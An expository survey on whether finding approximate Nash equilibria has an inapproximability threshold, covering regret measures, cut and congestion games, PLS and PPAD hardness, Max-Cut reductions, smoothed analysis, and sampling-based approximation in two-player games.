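# Is there an inapproximability threshold for approximate Nash equilibria?

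## Games, approximate equilibria and what a threshold would be

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player of a game, such that no player can gain by changing only her own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. His proof does not give a fast way to find one, and work since the 1990s suggests that no fast way exists for general two-player games or for many games in which players do not randomise. Some games with three or more players and whole-number payoffs have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which cannot be written exactly as fractions.

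Researchers have therefore turned to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain much by deviating. For several of the best-known classes of games, they do not yet know how small that gain can be if a computer has to find the strategies in reasonable time. An inapproximability threshold would be a fixed level of accuracy at which the task changes from feasible to infeasible.

### Strategies and regret

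A game consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A player uses a pure strategy if she picks a single action, and a mixed strategy if she draws her action at random with probabilities she chooses. The players' draws are independent. A profile lists one strategy per player. A two-player game is called a bimatrix game because its payoffs fit into two matrices, one for each player.

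Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability.

A player's regret at a profile is the most she could gain by deviating from it. If U_i(σ) is player i's expected payoff at the profile σ, and U_i(a, σ₋ᵢ) is what she would expect from playing action a against the others' strategies, then her regret is

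max over a of U_i(a, σ₋ᵢ) − U_i(σ).

We only need to check deviations to single actions, because the payoff of a mixed deviation is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions. At a Nash equilibrium, every player's regret is zero.

The usual relaxation of Nash equilibrium scales all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and allows each player a regret of at most ε, which gives an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, or ε-NE. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that every profile is a 1-NE, since no player can gain more than 1 by deviating. The problem is therefore nontrivial only for ε below 1. A looser version, the weak approximate equilibrium, lets a fixed fraction of the players violate the condition by any amount.

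An ε-NE restricts only a player's average payoff, so she can still play a bad action occasionally. For example, if one action is worth 1 to her and another is worth 0, and she plays the second with probability 0.1, her regret is 0.1. An ε-well-supported equilibrium, or ε-WSNE, requires every action that a player uses with positive probability to have a payoff within ε of her best response's, which rules out this example for every ε below 1. Every ε-WSNE is an ε-NE, because if the payoff of each action she uses is within ε of the best, so is their average. The example shows that the converse is false.

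### Cut games and the multiplicative measure

Pure equilibria have a separate literature that measures approximation differently, and cut games are the simplest example. The players are the nodes of a graph whose edges have non-negative weights. Each player puts her node on the left or the right, and her utility is the total weight of her edges that cross between the sides. Caragiannis and Jiang (2022), in *Computing better approximate pure Nash equilibria in cut games via semidefinite programming*, define a ρ-move as a change of side that multiplies the mover's utility by more than ρ, where ρ is greater than 1. A state in which no player has a ρ-move is a ρ-approximate pure equilibrium. In games where players minimize costs, a ρ-move divides the mover's cost by more than ρ.

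The example is a triangle with nodes a, b and c and edge weights of 3 on ab, 2 on bc and 1 on ac. Swapping left and right doesn't change any player's utility, so the game has four distinct states. In the table, an arrow points from a player's current utility to the utility she would get by switching sides.

| State | Weight of the cut | a | b | c | Largest factor any player can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
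| all on one side | 0 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 3 | unbounded |
| c alone | 3 | 1 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 0 | 3 |
| a alone | 4 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 2 |
| b alone | 5 | 3 → 1 | 5 → 0 | 2 → 1 | no gain |

When a is alone on her side, neither a nor b can gain by moving, but c can double her utility from 1 to 2 by joining a. So the state is a 2-approximate equilibrium but not an exact one. If c moves, b is left alone, the weight of the cut rises from 4 to 5, and no player can gain by moving again.

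The cut gained exactly what c gained. When a player changes sides, only her own edges enter or leave the cut, so the change in the cut's total weight always equals the change in her utility. A function of the state that rises whenever a single player improves her own utility is called a potential function, and games that have one are potential games. In cut games the potential is exact because the two changes are equal. Every potential game with finitely many states has a pure equilibrium, because if players make improving moves one at a time, the potential keeps rising, so no state can recur and the process must stop. In the triangle, starting with all three nodes together, c might leave (cut weight 3), then b might join her (4), and then c might switch back (5).

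Finding an equilibrium in a cut game is difficult only because each player must commit to one side. If mixed strategies were allowed, every player could choose her side by tossing a fair coin, and this would be an exact mixed equilibrium whatever the weights. Each neighbour would land opposite her with probability one half, so she would expect half the total weight of her edges on either side and could not gain by deviating. In the triangle, a would expect 2, b would expect 2.5 and c would expect 1.5.

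We cannot say whether a 2-approximate equilibrium is better or worse than a 0.3-NE, because the two measures do not convert into each other. Adding a positive constant to all payoffs shrinks the ratios but leaves every gain unchanged, while multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant changes the gains but not the ratios. In the triangle no player can earn more than 5, so after division by 5 the state with a alone leaves c with a regret of 0.2. If we attach a fourth node d to a by an edge of weight 1000, and place d opposite a, the largest possible payoff becomes 1004 and c's regret after rescaling falls to about 0.001. The state is then very nearly an equilibrium by the additive measure, although c can still double her payoff.

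Dividing each player's payoffs by her own maximum would fix this in cut games, where the values of a player's two options always add up to the full weight of her edges. It does not help in general, because a player's options may be worth 0.001 and 0.01 at the current profile while some other profile gives her a payoff of 1. In the opposite direction, a bound on the factor by which a player can improve gives a weak bound on her regret. If she can multiply her payoff by at most ρ, her regret is at most 1 − 1/ρ, which for ρ = 2 is half the payoff range.

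### Games with many players and short descriptions

The full payoff table for a game with n players and two actions each has n·2ⁿ entries, which is too many to store when n is 100. Researchers who study large games therefore focus on classes of games with short descriptions, and they call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial in the length of the description.

In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on her own action and those of her neighbours in a graph. If every player has three neighbours and two actions, sixteen numbers describe each player's payoffs, however many players there are. A polymatrix game is a graphical game in which the two endpoints of every edge play a two-player game. Each player uses the same strategy in all her games, and her total payoff is the sum of her payoffs in them. Cut games are polymatrix games in which each endpoint of an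 edge of weight w gets a payoff of w from that edge if the two endpoints choose different sides, and zero otherwise.

Congestion games model traffic and other kinds of shared use. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, from the sets available to her. The cost of each resource depends on how many players use it, and a player's cost is the sum over her resources. These games also have a potential. A resource with k users contributes the sum of its costs with one user, with two, and so on up to k, and the total adds these contributions over all resources. A player who switches routes removes the last term at each road she leaves and adds a new last term at each road she joins, so the total changes by exactly as much as her own cost. The total therefore falls when she lowers her cost, and its negative is a potential function in the sense above.

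### Why NP-hardness does not fit

Computer scientists usually argue that a problem is intractable by proving it NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. These proofs use reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B, together with a fast way to turn a solution of the B instance back into a solution of the A instance. If such a reduction exists and A is hard, then B is hard too.

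This treatment is hard to apply to equilibrium problems. As Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asking whether a game has a Nash equilibrium is trivial because the answer is always yes. Asking for the equilibrium itself raises a second obstacle. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) explains it using satisfiability (SAT), the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true.

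A reduction from SAT to finding an equilibrium would turn each formula into a game, and any equilibrium of that game into either a satisfying assignment or the verdict that none exists. If a formula has no satisfying assignment, its game still has an equilibrium. A checker given that equilibrium could confirm that it is one, then run the second half of the reduction to get the verdict "unsatisfiable". Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short, checkable proof, and NP would equal co-NP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have such proofs. Complexity theorists regard this as almost as unlikely as P = NP. *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019) states that finding a Nash equilibrium is not NP-hard unless NP = co-NP.

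The argument requires that a solution always exists and that a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Every travelling-salesman instance has a shortest tour, but finding it is NP-hard, and nobody knows a quick way to check that a given tour is the shortest. An equilibrium can be checked quickly by comparing each player's payoff with what she would get from her other strategies.

The class TFNP consists of problems that always have a solution and whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Theorists do not expect TFNP to contain complete problems, meaning problems to which all others in the class reduce, so they have divided it according to the argument that guarantees a solution. Two of the resulting classes, PLS and PPAD, cover the equilibria discussed so far. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) gives a representative problem for each: finding pure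 equilibria in games that are sure to have them for PLS, and finding mixed equilibria in two-player games for PPAD.

PLS stands for polynomial local search. A problem in this class has a set of candidate solutions, a score for each candidate, and a fast procedure that either finds a better-scoring neighbour or determines that there is none. The task is to find a candidate with no better neighbour, which must exist because there are finitely many candidates. For a cut game, the candidates are the states, the score is the weight of the cut, and two states are neighbours if they differ in one player's side. A local optimum is therefore a pure equilibrium. Repeatedly moving to a better neighbour may take exponentially many steps, because a weight with n digits can be as large as 10ⁿ and each move may increase the cut only slightly. Both local maximum cut and pure equilibrium in congestion games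 are complete for PLS, according to *CLS* (2017), so a fast algorithm for either would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class.

New hardness proofs still start from cuts in graphs. *Compensation Design* (2026) studies a game in which each agent is either in or out of a group. The paper proves that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete by building such a game from any weighted graph and showing that every pure equilibrium gives a cut that no single node can improve by switching sides.

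PPAD rests on a different guarantee. It contains every problem that reduces to End-of-Line, which concerns a directed graph where each node has at most one incoming and one outgoing arrow, so the graph consists of paths and loops. The graph may have 2ⁿ nodes, far too many to list, so it is described by two short circuits that compute the node before and the node after any given one. Given a node where a path begins, the task is to find another end of a path. One must exist, because the path from the given node can never return to a node it has passed, and the graph is finite, so the path has to stop. Following it step by step may take exponential time.

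Fixed-point theorems connect End-of-Line to games. Nash used one to prove that equilibria exist, and such theorems have combinatorial proofs that follow a path like the one in End-of-Line. Between 2005 and 2009, a series of papers gave a reduction in the other direction, from End-of-Line to computing an equilibrium, eventually even for two-player games. In Aaronson's words, finding an equilibrium is "as close to NP-complete as it could possibly be".

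PPAD-hardness and PLS-hardness are weaker evidence of intractability than NP-hardness. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for a complete problem of either class, and *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) cites proofs that PPAD is hard if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. But if P equalled NP, every problem in TFNP, which contains both classes, could be solved in polynomial time. P versus NP was still unsolved in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), so all hardness results about equilibria remain conditional.

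### Between polynomial and exponential time

For games with a fixed number of players and a fixed ε, "hard" means that finding an ε-NE can take quasi-polynomial time, roughly N^(log N) steps for a game of size N. For N = 1000, an algorithm that takes N³ steps needs a billion, one that takes N^(log₂ N) needs about 10³⁰, and one that takes 2^N needs about 10³⁰¹. Quasi-polynomial algorithms are impractical for large games, but they are much faster than any known algorithm for End-of-Line.

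Finding an ε-NE at a fixed ε in these games is therefore almost certainly not PPAD-complete, or else every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. To rule out a polynomial-time algorithm, researchers need a stronger assumption, usually PPAD-ETH, which states that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time in the size of its two circuits. Under PPAD-ETH, *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proves that the quasi-polynomial running time is essentially the best possible for some constant ε. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extends this result to errors that shrink as the game grows, assuming one more conjecture.

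The name PPAD-ETH comes from the exponential time hypothesis, an older assumption about a version of SAT. Recent preprints from OpenAI and Anthropic report faster algorithms for SAT that would refute that assumption. Deng and colleagues note that the reported results do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH, because they save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent and the usual statement of PPAD-ETH already allows savings of that size.

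### Three possible answers

Every 0.1-NE is also a 0.2-NE. So for any class of games, the values of ε for which a polynomial-time algorithm can find an ε-NE form an interval up to 1, and the question is where that interval begins.

For generalized circuits, which are closely related to these problems, a larger tolerance need not make the problem easier. A generalized circuit is a network of arithmetic and logical gates, possibly with loops, and solving one means finding values between 0 and 1 that satisfy every gate up to an error ε. Many hardness proofs for games use such circuits. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) gives the example of a NOT gate with input 0.18 and output 0.5. At ε = 1/6, the gate is satisfied because 0.18 is too large to count as a zero, so the output can take any value. At ε = 0.2, the input counts as a zero, so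 the output must be at least 0.8 and 0.5 no longer satisfies the gate.

In games, the range of approximations that polynomial-time algorithms can attain may begin in three places. It may extend down to 0, or to 1 for the multiplicative measure, so that algorithms attain any accuracy and there is no threshold. The running time must be polynomial for each fixed ε, but it may grow quickly as ε shrinks, for instance like N^(1/ε). Anonymous games with a fixed number of actions are an example. In these games a player's payoff depends on her own action and on how many others choose each action, but not on who they are. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found a polynomial-time algorithm for them for every fixed ε. Such algorithms can exist even if it is hard to find exact equilibria, or approximate equilibria for an ε that shrinks as the game grows.

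The range may also begin at a constant strictly in between, which is a threshold in the full sense. Graphical games with two actions per player have one at ε = 1/2. A player who chooses between her actions by tossing a fair coin has regret equal to half the difference between their payoffs, which is never more than 1/2. Deng and colleagues report that the problem is PPAD-hard for every constant below 1/2. The proof starts from a discrete problem that Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues introduced in *Pure-Circuit* (2022) for proving such hardness results, and which they used to settle the complexity of finding an ε-WSNE in two-action polymatrix games. Generalized circuits also have a sharp threshold. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time from 1/6 upwards.

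The remaining possibility is that every nontrivial accuracy is hard. When the requirement changes from ε-NE to ε-WSNE, the same two-action graphical games become PPAD-hard to solve for every constant ε below 1, so the answer depends on the measure of approximation as well as on the games. For pure equilibria, the same happens in general congestion games, where finding a ρ-approximate equilibrium is hard for every factor ρ.

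Nobody has located the accuracy at which finding an approximate equilibrium becomes hard, either in bimatrix games or in cut games. For bimatrix games, Rubinstein's theorem rules out arbitrary accuracy in polynomial time, assuming PPAD-ETH, but it gives no usable value for the constant ε at which the problem is hard. The best polynomial-time algorithm reaches an ε of about 0.31. For cut games, Caragiannis and Jiang reach ρ = 2.7371 in polynomial time. The only hardness result there is that exact equilibria are PLS-hard to find, which is consistent with a fast algorithm for every ρ above 1.

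## 1991 to 2008: exact equilibria in cut games and all approximations in general congestion games

The hardness of exact equilibria in cut games comes from Flip, a problem about Boolean circuits. *How Easy Is Local Search?* (Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1988) defined the class PLS and proved that Flip is complete for it. An instance of Flip is a circuit with n input bits and m output bits. The task is to find an input for which changing any single bit does not increase the output, read as a binary number. *Simple Local Search Problems That Are Hard to Solve* (Schäffer and Yannakakis, 1991) reduced Flip to finding a locally maximal cut, which is a pure equilibrium of the cut game, and so proved that this problem is also PLS-complete. The reduction turns each circuit into a weighted graph, and each locally maximal cut of that graph into a solution of the Flip instance.

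### Simulating a circuit with edge weights

If one edge is heavier than all the others combined, its two endpoints are on opposite sides in every equilibrium. We can call one endpoint's side 0 and the other's side 1, and read the side of every node as a bit. A node g acts as a logic gate if we join it to nodes a and b and to a node fixed at 1, by three edges of equal weight w. The best side for g is the one opposite the majority of these three neighbours, so g takes side 1 if a and b are both 0, and side 0 otherwise. So g computes the NOR of a and b, and NOR gates suffice to build any circuit.

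An edge affects both of its endpoints, so the position of g also affects a's payoff. For the signal to run only forwards, the edges leading out of a gate must be much lighter than those leading in. Here g gains at least w by taking the correct side, so its edges to later gates must weigh less than w in total. If every gate feeds two later ones, the weights more than halve at each step, and after a hundred steps they have fallen by a factor of more than 2¹⁰⁰. The reduction can use weights this large because 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 binary digits to write down. In *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely*, Elsässer and Tscheuschner (2010) let the weights fall by a factor of about a thousand from each gate to the next.

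Evaluating a circuit gate by gate is fast, so gates alone do not make a game hard. The graph must also feed the circuit's result back into its input. The standard method is due to Mark Krentel, and *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems* (Scheder and Tantow, 2025) describes it in detail. The method uses two copies of the circuit, extended so that each also computes the best neighbour of its current input. Suppose the active copy holds the input 0110, whose value is 5, and finds that 0111 has value 6. The idle copy takes 0111 as its input and evaluates it. Because 6 is more than 5, the copies swap roles, and the newly active copy passes an improved input to the other. The process stops only when the active copy's input has no better neighbour, and that input solves the Flip instance.

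The difficult step is transferring the new input. An input node of the idle copy has very heavy edges to that copy's gates, while the new bit arrives from the far end of the other copy, where the weights are smallest. Elsässer and Tscheuschner's graph therefore puts the idle copy's gates into a reset state, in which each input node's heavy edges balance between the two sides, so a very light edge can determine which side the node takes.

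### Long improvement sequences and small degrees

Schäffer and Yannakakis also introduced tight reductions, a stricter kind that carries over the length of improvement sequences. Some instances of Flip have starting points from which every sequence of improving moves is exponentially long, so some cut games do too. Computing an equilibrium that improving moves can reach from a given starting state is also PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, which contains NP.

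Michel and Scott (2023), in *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, give a simple explicit example. Their graph consists of layers of eight nodes. When the first node of a layer moves, the other seven follow one by one, triggering the full sequence of the layer below three times. If Lₙ is the number of moves with n layers, then Lₙ = 3Lₙ₋₁ + 8 and L₀ = 2, which gives Lₙ = 6·3ⁿ − 4. A graph with 20 layers has 164 nodes and needs about 21 billion moves. Exactly one node can improve at every point, so choosing moves differently cannot shorten the sequence. A few edges have negative weights, which reward their endpoints for being on the same side, so the example goes slightly beyond cut games as defined above.

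No node in this graph has more than four neighbours. How many neighbours the nodes need before exact equilibria become hard to find is almost settled:

| Maximum degree | Improvement sequences | Finding an exact equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | at most about n² moves | polynomial time |
| 4 | exponentially long from some states | open |
| 5 or more | exponentially long from some states | PLS-complete |

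Svatopluk Poljak proved the bound for degree three in 1995. Monien and Tscheuschner gave the first exponential example at degree four. Their example uses 28 nodes per layer, while Michel and Scott's uses eight. Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved completeness at degree five. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos, 2022) extends this result to cuts into k parts, for which degree k + 3 is enough. Completeness at degree four was still open in October 2026, according to *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026).

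To reduce the maximum degree to five, Elsässer and Tscheuschner had to replace the nodes with many neighbours, which they call comparing nodes. The edges of a comparing node come in pairs of equal weight, each pair at least twice as heavy as the next, plus one still lighter edge. If the two neighbours in a pair are on opposite sides of the cut, their edges cancel. The heaviest pair that does not cancel determines the node's side, or the lightest edge does if all pairs cancel. The node thus compares two binary numbers whose leading digits come from the heaviest pair. The proof replaces each comparing node with a chain of nodes that have at most five neighbours each and together produce the same result.

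The long sequences at degree four are only weak evidence that the equilibria there are hard to find. Heimann and colleagues construct a problem whose variables form a path, with five possible values per variable. With 61 variables, local search from a certain starting point must take 2³³ − 7 steps, about 8.6 billion, although an algorithm that works along the path quickly finds even the global optimum. Michel and Scott's cut graphs are also path-like. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) shows that they have pathwidth four, which roughly means that an algorithm can sweep through them while keeping track of five nodes at a time. Known algorithms find a maximum cut of such graphs in polynomial time, and a maximum cut is an equilibrium.

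### What an approximate equilibrium loses

The reduction relies on players who respond to a very light edge when their heavy edges cancel, but a player in an approximate equilibrium need not respond. Suppose a player has one neighbour on the left and one on the right, each joined to her by an edge of weight 100, and a third neighbour joined by an edge of weight 1. The heavy edges give her 100 on either side, so she earns 100 on the same side as the third neighbour and 101 on the opposite side. Her choice is meant to encode the third neighbour's position, but a 1.01-approximate equilibrium allows her to choose either side, so that bit of information may be lost.

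The ratios in the constructions are far closer to 1. In the top layer of Michel and Scott's graph with 20 layers, the third node has two edges of weight 5·8²⁰ and one of weight 1, so its move multiplies its utility by about 1 + 2·10⁻¹⁹. For any ρ above this ratio, that move is not a ρ-move, so the graph's sequence of 21 billion moves is not a sequence of ρ-moves.

The theorem covers values of ρ extremely close to 1. If all weights are whole numbers and no player's edges weigh more than W in total, every improving move multiplies the mover's utility by more than 1 + 1/W. A ρ-approximate equilibrium with ρ = 1 + 1/W is therefore exact, and finding one is PLS-hard. But W is exponentially large in the hard instances, so this does not prove hardness for any constant ρ above 1.

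In 2004, Orlin, Punnen, Abraham and Schulz published a fast approximation scheme that applies to local search problems of this kind, but it does not settle the question either. It finds states in which no single move improves the total score by more than a small percentage, and a player in such a state can still have a move that improves her own utility by much more. In the earlier triangle with an extra edge of weight 1000, c could double her utility, but the weight of the cut would rise only from 1004 to 1005. Caragiannis and Jiang call approximations of the potential function and approximate equilibria "unrelated notions".

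### Random changes to the weights

Exponential sequences of improving moves seem to be rare in practice. Johnson and colleagues had already remarked on how easily local search finds local optima, and the conflict between this experience and the worst case motivated Angel, Bubeck and colleagues (2016) to carry out a smoothed analysis. In a smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the weights, random noise then changes each one slightly, and we ask how many improving moves local search can make. A parameter φ bounds the probability density of the noise, so a larger φ allows less noise.

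Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved the first such result for local Max-Cut, for graphs in which every node has at most about log n neighbours. When a node changes sides, its gain is the sum of its edge weights, with a plus sign for edges that enter the cut and a minus sign for edges that leave it. For a fixed pattern of signs, the probability that this sum falls between 0 and a small number η is at most φη. A node with d neighbours has 2^d patterns, so the probability that any of the n nodes can make an improving move worth less than η is at most n·2^d·φη. If d = log₂ n, this equals n²φη, which is small when η is well below 1/(φn²). With high probability, every improving move then adds at least η to the cut. The total edge weight is polynomial when each weight is at most 1, so the number of moves is polynomial too.

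In denser graphs 2^d is too large for this argument, so researchers instead bound the total gain over runs of consecutive moves. Etscheid and Röglin proved that φ·n^(O(log n)) moves suffice in every graph, and later work reduced the exponent to O(√log n). For complete graphs, Angel and colleagues proved a polynomial bound in *Local Max-Cut in Smoothed Polynomial Time*, which Bibak, Carlson and Chandrasekaran (2021) improved to about φ·n^7.83. In *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs*, Schwartzman extended a polynomial bound to graphs whose edges can be split into slightly fewer than log n forests, even if some nodes have very many neighbours. No polynomial bound is known for arbitrary graphs.

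Some kinds of local search can be slow despite noise. Michel and Scott show that an algorithm that may move up to three nodes at once can take 2^(Ω(√n)) steps even if all the weights are random. Some of these steps move three nodes where moving one of them alone would gain more, so a greedier version might be fast. The result also doesn't concern equilibria, which only require that no single player can gain by moving.

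These results show that, for single moves, the hard instances depend on exact cancellation between heavy edges. If we change each weight in the 100-100-1 example at random by up to 5, the two heavy edges will probably differ by more than 1. The third neighbour then no longer affects the player's choice, and a circuit built from such players stops working.

Adding small random noise to the weights and finding an exact equilibrium of the new game yields an approximate equilibrium of the original, but the known bounds do not make this fast. If every weight changes by at most one per cent, no player can multiply her utility by more than 1.01/0.99, or about 1.02, by moving in the original game. But the number of moves in the bounds above grows in proportion to φ, the maximum density of the noise. If the heaviest edge has weight 1 and the lightest has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, one per cent noise on the lightest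 edge has a density of about 50·2¹⁰⁰. Smoothed analysis gives useful bounds only if the noise is much larger than the weights of the very light edges, and players who have only light edges may then be able to improve their utility by a large factor in the original game.

### Congestion games are hard for every factor

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding an exact pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. In *Inapproximability of Pure Nash Equilibria*, Skopalik and Vöcking (2008) showed that in general congestion games, finding an α-approximate equilibrium is also PLS-complete for every α > 1 computable in polynomial time. This holds even if α grows with the game, for instance as 2ⁿ for n players. Some games also have starting states from which every sequence of moves to an α-approximate equilibrium is exponentially long, if each move must lower the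 mover's cost by a factor of α.

Their reduction also starts from Flip, in a version where the goal is a small output. As they explained in a talk, *Inapproximability of Congestion Games* (2007), they build the circuit from NAND gates, whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 1. Each gate has two input players and an output player, who each choose a "zero" or a "one" strategy. In gate i, the three "one" strategies share a resource that is free for up to two users and costs α^(2i) each for three. Each input player's "zero" strategy shares a resource with the output player's "zero" strategy, and this resource is free for one user and costs α^(2i) each for two. If both inputs are one, the output player pays α^(2i) for playing one and nothing for playing zero. If at least one input is zero, she pays at least α^(2i) for playing zero and nothing for playing one.

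The gates nearest the input have the highest numbers. Let α be 10, and suppose the output player of gate 3 is also an input player at gates 2 and 1. Her cost is at least 10⁶ if she plays the wrong value, and at most 10⁴ + 10², incurred at the later gates, if she plays the right one. Correcting the gate therefore always reduces her cost by a factor of more than 10.

Feedback is again the hard part, because the players at the end of the circuit have much smaller costs than those at its input and cannot influence them directly. Skopalik and Vöcking added "clock" players, whose strategies differ greatly in cost. Together these players represent a number that counts down, triggering changes by the input players. Further circuits and a controller keep the number from falling below the circuit's current output, so the clock can stop only when no change of a single input bit would lower that output.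 In all other states some player has an enormous cost, and none of them is an equilibrium. The costs of any player's strategies always differ by a factor of at least α, so a player who cannot improve by that factor cannot improve at all.

Scheder and Tantow have since found a much shorter proof. They start from a logical formula made up of numbered clauses, each of which contains at most four variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has the required value. Clause j has weight 2^j, so it outweighs all lower-numbered clauses together. They first prove that it is PLS-complete to find an assignment that no change of a single variable improves, which takes most of the work, including a new solution to the feedback problem. The step from there to congestion games is brief:

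1. Each variable becomes a player with the strategies "true" and "false", and each clause becomes a resource.
2. A player uses the resources of those clauses that contain her variable but that her chosen value does not satisfy.
3. The resource of clause j is free until every player in the clause uses it, which means that the clause is violated. It then costs each of them (1 + α)^j.

Suppose that changing one variable improves the assignment, and let j be the highest-numbered clause whose status changes. Before the change clause j was violated, so the player paid at least (1 + α)^j. Afterwards she pays nothing for clause j or any clause above it, and at most

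1 + (1 + α) + … + (1 + α)^(j−1) = ((1 + α)^j − 1)/α

for those below. Her cost has fallen by a factor of more than α. With α = 9 and j = 3, for example, it falls from at least 1000 to at most 111. In an α-approximate equilibrium no player can improve by this factor, so no change of a single variable can improve the assignment.

With ordinary weights, the argument fails in the same way as for cuts. Scheder and Tantow give the example of a variable x that appears in the clauses "x" and "not x", each of weight 2, and in a third clause of weight 1. One of the two heavier clauses is always violated. The violated clauses containing x may therefore have total weight 3 with one value of x and 2 with the other, so the player for x improves by a factor of only 1.5 by switching.

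### Why cut games lack the gap

General congestion games allow the cost of a resource to jump by any factor when one more player arrives. A player can therefore belong to a very heavy clause that adds nothing to her cost under either strategy, as long as another player satisfies it. Her choice then depends only on lighter clauses, and it can still change her cost by a factor of α. The cost before the jump does not have to be zero, since Scheder and Tantow obtain the same result with exponential cost functions and with polynomials whose degree grows with the number of clauses. Polynomials of fixed degree rise too slowly for this proof, and games with such costs have efficient algorithms for approximate equilibria.

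Cut games can be written as congestion games with equally steep jumps. Each edge of weight w becomes two resources, one for each side, and each resource is free for one user but costs each user w if two use it. A player's cost is then the total weight of her uncut edges, which is also what she would earn in the cut game by switching sides, so she can improve by the same factor in both games. But her neighbour must be on one of the two sides, so every edge costs her its full weight on that side and nothing on the other. If two equally heavy edges connect her to neighbours on opposite sides, as in the 100-100-1 example, she pays for one of them whichever side she chooses.

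Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna (2010), in *Approximating Pure Nash Equilibrium in Cut, Party Affiliation, and Satisfiability Games*, state this property in terms of utilities. A player's utilities on the two sides always add up to the total weight of her edges. Caragiannis and Jiang derive from this that a ρ-move raises the mover's utility by more than (ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1) of that total. For ρ = 2 this fraction is a third, so a player never makes a 2-move in response to a very light edge alone.

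The factor ρ limits how much a signal can grow when it passes through a player like the one in the example. If she has two heavy edges of weight h that cancel and a light edge of weight s, her move multiplies her utility by 1 + s/h. This is more than ρ only if h is less than s/(ρ − 1). At ρ = 1.01, she can pass a signal on to edges almost 100 times as heavy as the one it came from. At ρ = 2, the signal cannot grow at all. Hardness might still be provable for factors close to 1, by returning the signal to the circuit's input through many small increases, but nobody has found such a proof.

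Scheder and Tantow's weights, which create the gap in congestion games, do not help with cuts either. If every edge outweighs all lighter edges together, a simple algorithm finds a maximum cut by going through the edges from heaviest to lightest and putting each one in the cut whenever the earlier choices allow it. Skopalik and Vöcking ended their 2007 talk by asking what happens in Max-Cut, and Bhalgat and colleagues wrote three years later that nothing was known about the inapproximability of cut games.

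## 2003 to 2009: mixed equilibria at vanishing and at constant error

An algorithm for approximate mixed equilibria in two-player games came before any proof that exact ones are hard to find. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, proved that every such game has an ε-NE in which both players use few of their actions. Some games have no exact equilibrium with this property. Suppose each of two players picks a number from 1 to N, and the first player wins if the numbers match and the second wins otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players choose uniformly from all N numbers. But if both choose uniformly from the numbers 1 to 10, the first player cannot gain by deviating, and the second can only raise her chance of winning from 0.9 to 1, so this is a 0.1-NE with ten actions each, however large N is.

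### Sampling from an exact equilibrium

Let each player have N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. A strategy is k-uniform if the player chooses uniformly at random from a fixed list of k actions, possibly with repeats. By the theorem, for every k of at least 12 ln N/ε², the game has an ε-NE in which both strategies are k-uniform.

The proof starts from an exact equilibrium (x, y), which exists by Nash's theorem. Draw k actions independently from x, and let x′ be the strategy that plays a random entry of this list. Construct y′ from y in the same way. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, states that the average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1 exceeds its expectation by t or more with probability at most e^(−2kt²). The same bound holds for falling short by t. The proof applies it to two kinds of payoff:

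1. Replacing x by x′ and then y by y′ should change each player's payoff by less than ε/4 per step, so by less than ε/2 overall. The probability that this fails for either player is at most 8e^(−kε²/8).
2. No action's payoff should rise by ε/2 or more when the opponent switches to her sampled strategy. For each of the 2N actions, the probability of such a rise is at most e^(−kε²/2).

If nothing fails, then for every action a of the first player,

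U(a, y′) < U(a, y) + ε/2 ≤ U(x, y) + ε/2 < U(x′, y′) + ε.

The middle step holds because (x, y) is an equilibrium. The first player's regret is therefore below ε, and the same argument applies to the second player. With k = 12 ln N/ε², the probability of failure is at most 8N^(−3/2) + 2N^(−5), which is less than 1 for every N ≥ 5, so at least one pair of lists gives an ε-equilibrium. For N = 1,000,000 the bound is about eight in a billion, so almost every sample gives one.

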